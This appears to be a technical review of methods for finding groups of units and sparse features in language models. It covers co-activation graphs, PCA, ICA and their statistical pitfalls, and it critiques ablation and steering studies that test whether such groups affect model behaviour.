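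PCA may still work on a narrow set of inputs. When features were active together, the toy networks tended to store them at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks do the same, PCA could work on text that activates only one group of such features, even though the layer as a whole is in superposition. When a toy network had room for only one of two correlated features, it stored their principal component.

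In real models, sparse features describe activations more compactly than principal components do. Delisle and Tan set aside the first principal component and allowed each method 64 coefficients per token to describe the rest of the activation. Across nine models, the next 64 principal components left 34% to 74% of the remaining variance unexplained. Choosing the 64 largest components separately for each token left 21% to 64%, and a standard sparse autoencoder left 12% to 32%. These results support using the learned dictionary, but they do not show that its features form groups.

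### Separating the features from the graph

An invented example shows how to tell the two explanations apart. A layer has two coordinates and stores four features. Features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions along the first axis, and features 3 and 4 do the same along the second, so $h_1 = f_1 - f_2$ and $h_2 = f_3 - f_4$. Each feature equals 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. When feature 1 is active, feature 3 is also active half the time and feature 4 the other half. Feature 2 is always active alone, and features 3 and 4 are never active together.

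| | The layer's two coordinates | The four features |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | two equal eigenvalues, so no preferred direction | first component loads on 1, 3 and 4, and hardly at all on 2 |
| Graph with a cut-off of 0.3 | no links | 1 linked to 3 and to 4, 2 isolated |

The two coordinates are uncorrelated because the contributions from feature 1 being active with feature 3 and with feature 4 cancel out. If the group had contained feature 2 instead of feature 1, the covariance matrix would have been the same, so no analysis of that matrix could show which of the two belongs to the group. Both methods fail on the coordinates and succeed on the features, so the improvement comes from using the features rather than from the choice of method.

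The features add information only because the encoder is nonlinear. If each feature's value were a weighted sum of the coordinates, $z = Eh$, the covariance of the features would be $ESE^\top$, which contains no information beyond $S$ and has no more nonzero eigenvalues than the layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder sets most of these sums to zero, which separates feature 1 from feature 2 in the example.

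A fair test of the graph would therefore compare it with PCA on the features' own activations. This is practical because the correlation matrix for 16,384 features takes only about one gigabyte to store. The test should apply varimax or k-means to all the components above the noise limit, not just the largest, because a group of ten features accounts for at most 0.06% of the variance in that matrix.

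Linear methods find structure among learned features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied SVD to the features' encoder directions and found that the residual stream seemed to consist of two separate subspaces. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) measures how varied the combinations of active features are, using the eigenvalues of their co-activation matrix. The same matrix could also be used to build a graph. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that in toy models that use their full capacity, every feature lies within a single eigenspace of the matrix $WW^\top$. If the features are independent and equally variable, this matrix is proportional to the covariance matrix of the activations. PCA on the activations would then separate features that lie in different eigenspaces, but not those that share one.

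An analyst may not always need learned features, because a network of neurons might show some of the same groups as a network of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they learn to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, including three features from a publicly released transcoder in a case study of the word "red" in Gemma 3 4B.

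### Coincidences between rare features

Sparse features are inactive on most tokens, so their correlations are easy to misjudge. Suppose two unrelated features are each active on 100 of a million tokens. The expected number of tokens on which both are active is $100 \times 100 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.01$, so about 99% of such pairs are never active together. A single shared token gives a correlation of about 0.01. The nominal standard error for a million tokens is 0.001, so this correlation appears to be ten standard errors from zero.

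About one pair in a hundred has a value that extreme, which would practically never occur in a normal distribution. The standard error correctly describes the average spread, but almost all of that spread comes from the few pairs that coincide.

A dictionary of 16,384 such features has 134 million pairs, and about 1.3 million of them would be active on the same token at least once by chance. Keeping the strongest 1% of pairs, a common density for climate networks, would also give about 1.3 million links. If the features were all unrelated, nearly every link would come from a single token on which both features were active.

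Requiring more coincidences quickly removes the false links. By chance, about 6,500 pairs would coincide at least twice, about 20 at least three times, and probably none four times. In this example, a cut-off of 0.035 would exclude almost every false link, although it would seem far too low for neurons or heads.

The choice of measure matters too. If features $i$ and $j$ are active on $n_i$ and $n_j$ of $M$ tokens and coincide on $n_{ij}$, the phi coefficient and the Jaccard similarity are

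$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{M n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i n_j (M-n_i)(M-n_j)}}, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}.$$

Phi is the Pearson correlation between two features when each is recorded only as active or inactive on each token. Jaccard is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. The table shows both measures computed over a million tokens.

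| Tokens with each feature | Coincidences | Expected by chance | Phi | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 100 and 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 100 and 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

The Jaccard index does not subtract the overlap expected by chance. In the third row, two unrelated but common features score higher than the rare pair in the second row, which are active together 500 times as often as expected. Common features therefore tend to become the hubs of a Jaccard network. Phi avoids this error because it is zero for unrelated features of any frequency.

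*MetaSAEs* (2026) relies on this property, arguing that changes in firing rates alone cannot alter phi. But firing rates do limit how high phi can be. In the last row, the rarer feature is never active without the more common one, yet phi is only 0.099, the maximum for features with those frequencies. This pattern would arise if one feature responded to all verbs and another to a single rare verb, and neither measure identifies it well.

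The ordinary Pearson correlation also uses the size of each activation, which makes it more sensitive to single tokens. Suppose each of two features has the value 1 on 99 tokens and 10 on one token. If the only token where both are active is the one where both equal 10, phi is still 0.01, but the Pearson correlation is 0.50. About 134 of 134 million unrelated pairs would overlap in this way.

Comparing the number of coincidences with the number expected from the two frequencies is safer than applying one cut-off to any of these measures. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison when it uses Jaccard scores to look for features in one dictionary that have no counterpart in another. It compares the scores with those of random sets of tokens of the same size and finds that rarity alone explains some of the low scores. Shilov and colleagues' rule for neurons, which combines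 a minimum count with a comparison to chance, would also suit sparse features.

Even a correct count for the whole corpus can mislead, because how often a feature is active depends on the type of text. Suppose two features are active only in computer code, which makes up 1% of the million tokens, and each is active on 100 of the 10,000 code tokens. If they are unrelated within code, they should coincide once on average, rather than the 0.01 times expected if their activations were spread at random over the whole corpus. About 63% of such pairs would coincide at least once. A graph of all the features would contain a community of code features. The community would accurately reflect the mixture of texts, but its members might have nothing in common except being active in code.

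### Lobes in Gemma 2

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported communities of this kind in *The Geometry of Concepts*, an early study of feature co-occurrence. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They divided 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block. They then converted the counts into similarities with phi, Jaccard and three other measures, and grouped the features by spectral clustering without a hard threshold.

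With two clusters, or "lobes", one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe mostly split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures.

Using blocks reduces the problem of rare features. On average, 41 features are active per token, so a typical feature is active on 0.25% of tokens. If those tokens were scattered at random, the feature would appear in nearly half of all blocks. But features that share a block may be active hundreds of tokens apart, so the clusters reflect what a passage is about rather than which features the model uses together.

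Li, Michaud and colleagues tested whether features that occur together also point in similar directions. They grouped the features a second time by the similarity of their directions and compared the two groupings. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Phi gave the best match in both tests. Its result was 954 standard deviations above that from shuffled labels in the first test, and 74 above that from random directions in the second.

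Those figures show that there is some relation, but with so many features even a modest one would be many standard deviations from zero. The match is still useful evidence because the directions come from the autoencoder's weights, not from the co-occurrence counts. It does not show that two or three is the natural number of lobes, since spectral clustering returns as many clusters as the analyst requests.

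PCA on the phi matrix would probably find the same broad division, because spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a closely related matrix and the contrast between code and English affects thousands of features. The study applied PCA to the features' directions rather than their co-occurrence.

### A "connectome" of Gemma 3

*The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin, 2026) compares a language model's features with the cerebral cortex. Deng and Jin used transcoders with 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma 3 270M and 1B, and built a co-activation network for each layer from one million tokens of educational web text. They report that both models have four properties of cortical networks, with values close to those for the cortex: small-world structure, communities, scale-free hubs, and a mismatch between structural and functional connections.

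The abstract does not specify a null model, a rule for creating links or a threshold, and all three affect how much these findings mean. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) is a position paper on importing methods from network neuroscience. It argues that showing small-world structure requires comparison networks of the same density, and that showing hubs link mainly to one another requires comparison networks with the same degrees. Without such choices, it argues, claims about small-world structure or modularity "mainly report preprocessing choices".

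The transcoders come from the collection described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025). For every layer, the collection includes transcoders with 16,384 features, trained so that about 10 or about 100 are active per token. Over a million tokens, the average feature would be active about 610 times in the sparser version and 6,100 times in the denser one. Two unrelated features of average frequency would be active on the same token by chance an average of 0.37 and 37 times, respectively. A rule that links features after a single coincidence would therefore produce very different networks from the two versions.

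**Small-world structure.** A network of thresholded correlations can look small-world even when the underlying couplings are random. Co-activation adds a separate bias toward clustering, because every feature active on a token co-occurs with all the others active on it. A token with 100 active features contributes 4,950 co-active pairs and 161,700 triangles, and the network becomes more clustered as more of these pairs pass the threshold.

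A better null model would keep both the number of tokens on which each feature is active and the number of features active on each token. To create it, an analyst repeatedly picks two features and two tokens where one feature is active only on the first token and the other only on the second, then swaps the tokens on which they are active. This removes any tendency for particular features to be active together, but each token still creates a large group of features. If the real network has no more clustering than the shuffled one, its clustering comes from how many features are active at once.

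A feature's degree may mostly reflect how often it is active. In the sparser version, a feature active on 10% of tokens would by chance be active on the same token as an average feature about 61 times, compared with 0.06 times for a feature active on 100 tokens. Any rule based on raw counts would therefore make the common feature a hub. McDougall and colleagues report long-tailed activation frequencies for the collection's residual-stream features. If the transcoder features have similar frequencies, these could produce a long-tailed degree distribution without any special organisation. Thresholded Gaussian data can also produce such a distribution. Because the swapped data keeps every feature's frequency, it would also test whether frequency explains the degree distribution.

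Deng and Jin find that hubs and communities have interpretable meanings, including tokenisation, syntax, semantics and morphology. The network is therefore unlikely to be pure noise. But a hub that responds to common syntax could have many connections because that syntax appears often.

Communities in the feature network are harder to explain as an effect of thresholding alone, though random graphs can also have high modularity. They more likely reflect the subjects of the web pages. A useful control would be to build the same type of network from the words in the text. If its communities closely matched those of the features, the feature network would mostly describe the corpus.

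**Structure and function.** A mismatch between the structural and functional networks is weak evidence of a resemblance to the cortex, because noise in either network would also produce a mismatch. Li, Han and colleagues found a similar mismatch among attention heads.

Agreement between the two Gemma models does not settle these questions, because both analyses use the same text, the same procedure and dictionaries of the same size, and so could share biases. Similar small-world values for a brain and a language model also mean little unless the two networks match in size and density.

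In addition to standard network measures, Deng and Jin report that the network has a fractal exponent of about 1.35 at distances shorter than the diameter of a community. This exponent could be informative if the swapped data gave a different value.

### Small components and larger communities

Feature graphs may be most useful for finding small groups of features rather than large-scale organisation. An exploratory analysis looked for such groups in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 27B. It chose candidate neighbours for each feature by correlation, then used lasso regression to predict the feature from those candidates. It linked two features if each helped predict the other, which removes many indirect correlations.

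The analysis was repeated on 30 random samples of text and on shuffled versions of each. 57,047 links appeared in at least two samples, compared with 1,981 expected from the shuffled data. Only 302 links, among 227 features, appeared in all 30.

These 302 links formed one connected piece of 98 features, several separate pieces of five to nine features, and many tiny pieces that mostly consisted of near-duplicates. Each piece of five to nine features had a clear theme, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", or clauses that begin with "which", "who" or "that". A community search inside the large piece gave less coherent results. Many communities included a feature that didn't fit, and some were miscellaneous collections.

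A likely reason is that an algorithm that divides a connected piece must assign every feature to a group, as with unit D in the seven-unit example. A separate piece needs no such decision because it has no links to other features. But one person identified the themes by reading the features, without comparing them with random groups. The comparison with shuffled data also cannot rule out a shared topic or grammatical context.

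The small pieces would be hard to find among the leading principal components, since nine features out of 131,000 account for at most 0.007% of the variance in a correlation matrix. The analysis did not check whether varimax or k-means on a fuller set of components would find the same groups.

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) avoids a global cut-off. It selects the features relevant to a subject, counts how often they occur together in a textbook's sentences, and keeps each feature's strongest neighbours. This preserves groups with weak internal links, but it can also link an isolated feature to others it has no real relation to. The paper uses its graph to find "bridge concepts" between topics, and a few such links could create a false one.

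*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) instead builds a separate graph for each feature, linking tokens that appear near one another where the feature is strongly active. Comparing these graphs produced groups of punctuation, script and code features that comparing the features' directions did not. The paper calls the graph view "complementary rather than dominant". Interventions like those in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) are needed to test whether any of these groups affects what a model writes.

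### Groups that correlation misses

Features that represent parts of the same concept are not always active together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts whose values form a curve or surface in activation space, such as the days of the week, which form a loop. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that sparse autoencoders split these shapes among different features. With calendar years, for example, some features responded to the final digit and others to the decade.

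Two features that cover different parts of a curve may never be active on the same token, but this has little effect on their correlation. If each is active on 1% of tokens and they are never active together, their phi is −0.01, compared with 0 for two unrelated features. No practical threshold would separate the two cases.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each feature as $s_i = 1$ if active and $-1$ if not, and assigns each combination a probability:

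$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\right).$$

The terms $b_i$ account for how often each feature is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active, after allowing for the other features. A strong negative coupling can still place two features in the same group.

They compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability that one feature is active when another is gave the clearest groups. Pearson correlation and the similarity of the features' directions did not show the groups. Conditional probability may have helped because it can detect when a rare feature is active only alongside a more common one. In the last row of the earlier table, the probability that the common feature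 is active when the rare one is equals 1, although phi is 0.099.

The comparison used only nine features and judged each matrix by how clearly blocks appeared in it. In a full dictionary, the Ising method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected group related to uncertainty in scientific measurements. But Bhalla and colleagues call such recovery unreliable because many features respond to a mixture of things. The improvement came from replacing the correlation matrix, and PCA could use the new matrix too.

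PCA on the raw activations showed the shapes more clearly than individual features did. For the PCA, Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentences that varied mainly in one concept, such as the day of the week, so that a few components could capture most of the variation. This fits Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that PCA can work on narrow sets of inputs even when a layer uses superposition. But the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. In ordinary text, the days of the week would account for very little of the variance, and the leading components would probably describe something else.

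## Tests by ablation and other interventions

Units can correlate strongly without affecting anything the model writes, because they may all respond to a signal that no later layer uses. To find out whether a group matters, researchers intervene on it. Ablation disables the units by setting their activations to zero or to their averages, while steering raises or lowers the activations by a chosen amount. The researchers then measure the loss of accuracy or the shift in the model's predictions. A common measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

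$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are the probabilities of next token $w$ before and after the intervention. It is zero if the predictions stay the same.

### What to compare a group with

Disabling very active units tends to do damage whether or not they form a group. A fair test therefore compares the group with many random groups of the same size, from the same layers and with similar activity. If an analyst replaces each unit in group $g$ with its average, the mean squared change in the activations is about

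$$E(g)=\sum_{i\in g}S_{ii},$$

the sum of the units' variances. Ten units with a variance of 4 each give a change of 40, while ten with a variance of 1 give only 10. If the first ten do more harm, the size of the disturbance may be the whole explanation. Setting units to zero also adds the square of each unit's average, so a unit that is always large counts even if it hardly varies.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows how hard this matching is. It pairs each tested feature with another from the same layer that is active on the same prompt and has a direction of nearly the same length. Removing the tested features changed the score of a related token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for removing their partners. But the comparison favoured the tested features, because each was at its peak activation and the token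 was one associated with it.

A comparison with PCA needs some care, because a principal component is a direction rather than a group of units. One option is to disable the same number of units, choosing those with the largest loadings on a component, before or after varimax. Another is to remove the direction itself:

$$x' = x - v_k v_k^\top (x-\bar{x}).$$

This removes a variance of $\lambda_k$, so the analyst can choose components whose eigenvalues add up to $E(g)$ and compare the damage.

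A component with a large variance need not have a large effect. Delisle and Tan removed 50 influential sparse features, one at a time, from GPT-2, where the first component holds almost all the middle-layer variance. The increases in prediction loss totaled 4.83 nats. The total was 0.06 nats when they removed only the part of each feature along the first component, and 4.71 nats when they removed only the rest. This shows that a feature's effect can come almost entirely from directions with little variance, though it doesn't show what would happen if the first component itself were removed.

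Disabling a group of units can impair a network just because the group contains one vital unit. To test whether the units work together, an analyst can compare the effect of disabling them all with the sum of the effects of disabling each one alone. If the units can compensate for one another, the joint effect will be much larger. The test should use text that was not used to find the group. It should also include unrelated tasks, since disabling a group that carries out one function should leave most others intact.

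### Groups found by independent component analysis

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues tested groups that they found with a linear method. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which describes each neuron's activation as a weighted sum of independent signals $s_k(t)$, each with a variance of 1:

$$x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i \approx \sum_k a_{ik}s_k(t).$$

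The neurons with large weights $a_{ik}$ form group $k$, so the method applies a threshold to the weights rather than to correlations between neurons.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks and masked ten groups at once, which together contained less than 2% of the 9,216 neurons. As a control, they masked a random 15%.

| Task | Intact | Random 15% masked | Ten ICA groups masked |
|---|---|---|---|
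| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| SST-2 (film review sentiment) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| MNLI (inference) | 68.5% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 34.0% | 31.5% | 13.4% |

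The ICA groups did more damage on every task, although the random sample was at least seven times as large. But the control does not match the groups for activity, and ICA favours active neurons. Because the signals are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the squared weights of a neuron cannot add up to more than its own variance:

$$\sum_k a_{ik}^2 \le S_{ii}.$$

A cut-off of 2, for example, would exclude every neuron with a variance below 4. Masking the neurons with the highest variance might do as much harm, and this control would be easy to add.

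On AG News, masking the groups one at a time lowered accuracy by 16 to 29 percentage points for four of the ten groups and by at most 2.2 points for the other six. Group size did not explain the difference, since masking one group of 15 neurons lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and masking another of the same size lowered it by 18.6. The sizes of the ten groups add up to 366, twice as many neurons as the reported limit of 2% allows. If both tests used the same groups, many neurons must belong to more than one group, and a few shared neurons could be responsible for all the large drops in accuracy.

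In Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, masking ten groups reduced most scores to zero or near zero. On AG News, for example, ChatGLM3-6B fell from 91.3% to 0.3%. Guessing among the four topics would give about 25%, so the model had stopped producing usable answers, and the result is weak evidence about any particular skill. Liu and colleagues report no random control for these two models.

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the neurons in the ICA groups and masking the rest. With 830 neurons, or 9% of the total, GPT-2 scored 84.6% on AG News, and with 1,606 it matched the intact model. Some other scores are less informative. With 64 or more components, both larger models scored exactly 69.13% on CoLA, which is also the score for calling every sentence acceptable.

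The groups were much less consistent in the larger models. Liu and colleagues made ten templates from one set of texts and looked for similar groups in separate analyses of other texts. They found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components from a short text are too few to recover the same groups.

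These experiments show that a linear method can find groups with a large effect on behaviour without building a graph. If ablating a group found by a correlation network damages behaviour, that is therefore not enough to show that the network found something linear methods would miss. The experiments do not show that ICA's extra rotation improves on PCA, because Liu and colleagues did not mask groups chosen from the principal components.

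Later papers apply ICA groups to practical tasks. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses them to decide which neurons to keep when shrinking a model. Because the neurons in a group change with the input text, the method combines the neurons from as many groups as it can extract. *FNF* (2026) compares the groups in two models to judge whether the models belong to the same family.

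### Earlier lesion tests in image classifiers

Researchers had already tested clusters of neurons in image classifiers against better-matched random groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) grouped neurons by the weights between them. Trained networks usually divided into clusters more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled within each layer. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Casper, Hod and colleagues then argued that such clusters often perform distinct subtasks, even in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

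Many of the same researchers report the detailed lesion results in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021). They built one graph from the weights and another from squared rank correlations between activations, with no hard threshold. They used spectral clustering to divide each network into 16 or 32 clusters, then split each cluster by layer. They disabled each resulting group of neurons and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

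More groups than expected ranked near the top of these comparisons, but the typical group was not always important. In VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, ablating the groups found from activations did roughly 30% more damage than ablating random ones. In a small network for handwritten digits, it did about 20% less, even though an unusual number of groups were very damaging to remove. A few important groups can therefore make a whole division look significant.

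Disabling a cluster also generally reduced accuracy more evenly across image classes than disabling random neurons did, so the damage was not specific to particular kinds of image. Clusters from weights and from activations performed about equally well, so the activation graph had no clear advantage over the weight graph, which needs no data. Hod and colleagues did not match the random groups to the clusters by activity, or compare the clusters with groups from PCA.

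### Ablating groups from correlation graphs

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* comes closest to testing a thresholded correlation network in a language model. It runs Gemma 2 2B on a short prompt, such as one asking for the capital of China, and links sparse features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. It then removes features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each remaining connected piece of the graph is a candidate group.

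The intact model gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. When the researchers ablated the group associated with China, the most likely answers were the capitals of other countries, led by Madrid at 39%. They then ablated one group while amplifying another, for example replacing China with Nigeria, and counted how often the model gave the answer that matched the amplified group.

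| Task | Replace the concept, such as the country | Replace the relation, such as "capital of" | Replace both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These results show that the groups can control specific answers, at least for countries and translations. The steering tests also used prompts worded differently from those used to find the groups. But the researchers chose among the candidates partly by their effects, and for the translation and verb tasks they merged several candidates into one group.

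The correlations may also have contributed less to the result than the graph suggests. If two features are each active only on the word "China", their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, however strong each activation is. A cut-off of 0.9 would then group any features in successive layers that are active only on that word. A control would be to select those features directly, without building a graph, and steer with the same number of them. The study reports that its groups capture concepts more fully than single features, but steering with a single feature is also a smaller intervention.

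A small exploratory analysis of GPT-2 Small tested whether features from the same community have a stronger combined effect than features from different communities. It used 100 prompts about which sport an athlete plays and estimated each sparse feature's contribution to the correct answer. It linked features whose contributions correlated at 0.7 or more across the prompts, and kept the four communities with at least ten members. It then suppressed sets of one to four features, drawn either from a single community or from several.

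Suppressing sets from one community did no more harm than suppressing mixed sets. This may be because the members of a community perform the same function, so suppressing four leaves enough others to perform it. Comparing the effects of disabling whole communities and mixed groups of the same size would test this explanation.

In the same analysis, a feature's degree hardly predicted how much harm suppressing it did. Betweenness explained up to 15% of the variation in harm, and was a statistically significant predictor at three of the eight steering strengths after correction for multiple tests. This is a preliminary result from one narrow task and one cut-off. The analysis also did not adjust for the size of each feature's contribution, which could be related to both betweenness and harm.

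### Fine-tuning a community

Another approach is to train a community and see whether the model learns a related task better. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, tried this with Llama 2 and two models derived from it. Their units are whole weight matrices, such as the one that produces a layer's queries, and their graph does not use activations.

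They asked GPT-3.5 which of 53 cognitive skills each question in 174 data sets required. They then pruned the model separately for each data set and recorded the share of each matrix's weights that survived. The link between matrices $k$ and $l$ is

$$P_{kl}=\sum_s B_{sk}B_{sl}, \qquad B_{sk}=\sum_j n_{sj}m_{jk},$$

where $n_{sj}$ is the number of questions in data set $j$ that need skill $s$. The importance $m_{jk}$ is the surviving share of matrix $k$, reduced if pruning changed the model's accuracy on that data set. Repeated runs of the Louvain algorithm divided the graph into communities.

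For each community, Bhandari and colleagues chose data sets that required similar skills and trained only the matrices in that community. As a control, they trained a set in which each matrix was replaced by one of the same type from a layer or two away. Training the community changed the weights more than training the control set did, but accuracy was not clearly better. Training all the matrices worked best. They conclude that knowledge in these models is spread widely rather than localised by skill.

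The result has other possible explanations. A matrix from a neighbouring layer may do much the same job, so the control is demanding. The links may also be a poor guide to which matrices work together. The formula has only positive terms and subtracts no expected value, so matrices that keep most of their weights for every data set have strong links to one another. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn a task, which may not be where it already performs the task. The result is weak evidence against communities found from activations.

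### Linking units by their influence

Instead of finding groups by correlation and testing their effects afterwards, researchers can use the effects to build the graph. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, did this with directions rather than individual neurons. Like ICA, their method starts with PCA and rescales the components to equal variance. It then chooses a rotation according to what the next layer uses. If $J_t$ holds the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the rescaled activations on input $t$, the new directions are the eigenvectors of

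$$K=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} J_t^\top J_t.$$

The eigenvalues measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer, and the method drops directions whose eigenvalue is near zero. A high-variance signal that has no effect on later layers would be a leading principal component, but this method would drop it.

Bushnaq and colleagues built a graph linking directions in neighbouring layers, with the strength of each link set by how much one direction influences the other. They removed as many of the weakest links as they could without harming performance, and did the same for a graph of principal components. If a graph needs fewer links, its directions interact more sparsely, which should make the network easier to divide into parts.

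The first test used a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The new directions needed fewer links than PCA directions across the attention layer in all five training runs, and across the feed-forward layer in three of the five. In small image classifiers, they needed fewer in every layer and every run.

The method also isolated a single direction that distinguished animals from vehicles, a distinction PCA had spread over several components. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along this direction to its average for each image's true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The intervention gave the model part of the answer, but the improvement shows that later layers used the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

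On GPT-2 Small, the advantage was small and inconsistent. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the links with either set of directions before the prediction loss rose by 0.1. The new directions were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the graph showed no evidence of modularity. The team suspects that superposition is the cause, because no rotation can give each feature its own direction when features are in superposition.

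Bushnaq also co-wrote the later study by Shilov and colleagues, which links individual feed-forward neurons that often influence the same predictions. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each layer but only 4,096 residual-stream coordinates, so this approach can separate more features than a rotation of the residual stream.

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on new prompts by removing a community or by removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers. One community has six neurons, spread over six layers, that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing it gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. When they kept those six neurons, plus four that are influential on most kinds of text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, the median was 0.053.

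The random neurons are a weak control, because the method selects neurons for their influence and most neurons have little. Six influential neurons from other communities would be a better comparison. The test that keeps the community is more convincing, since so few neurons were enough to preserve the prediction. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, but removing several did a lot, so the effect depends on the group rather than on any single neuron.

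Removing the community also changed the predictions more than removing all but the four generally influential neurons did (median 3.15). Apparently, the remaining neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer when the community is missing, so the size of an ablation effect is not a simple measure of how much a group contributes.

Communities of this kind explain only a minority of predictions so far. On 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a community that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. The share was 8.7% for four or more layers and 3.3% for twelve or more.
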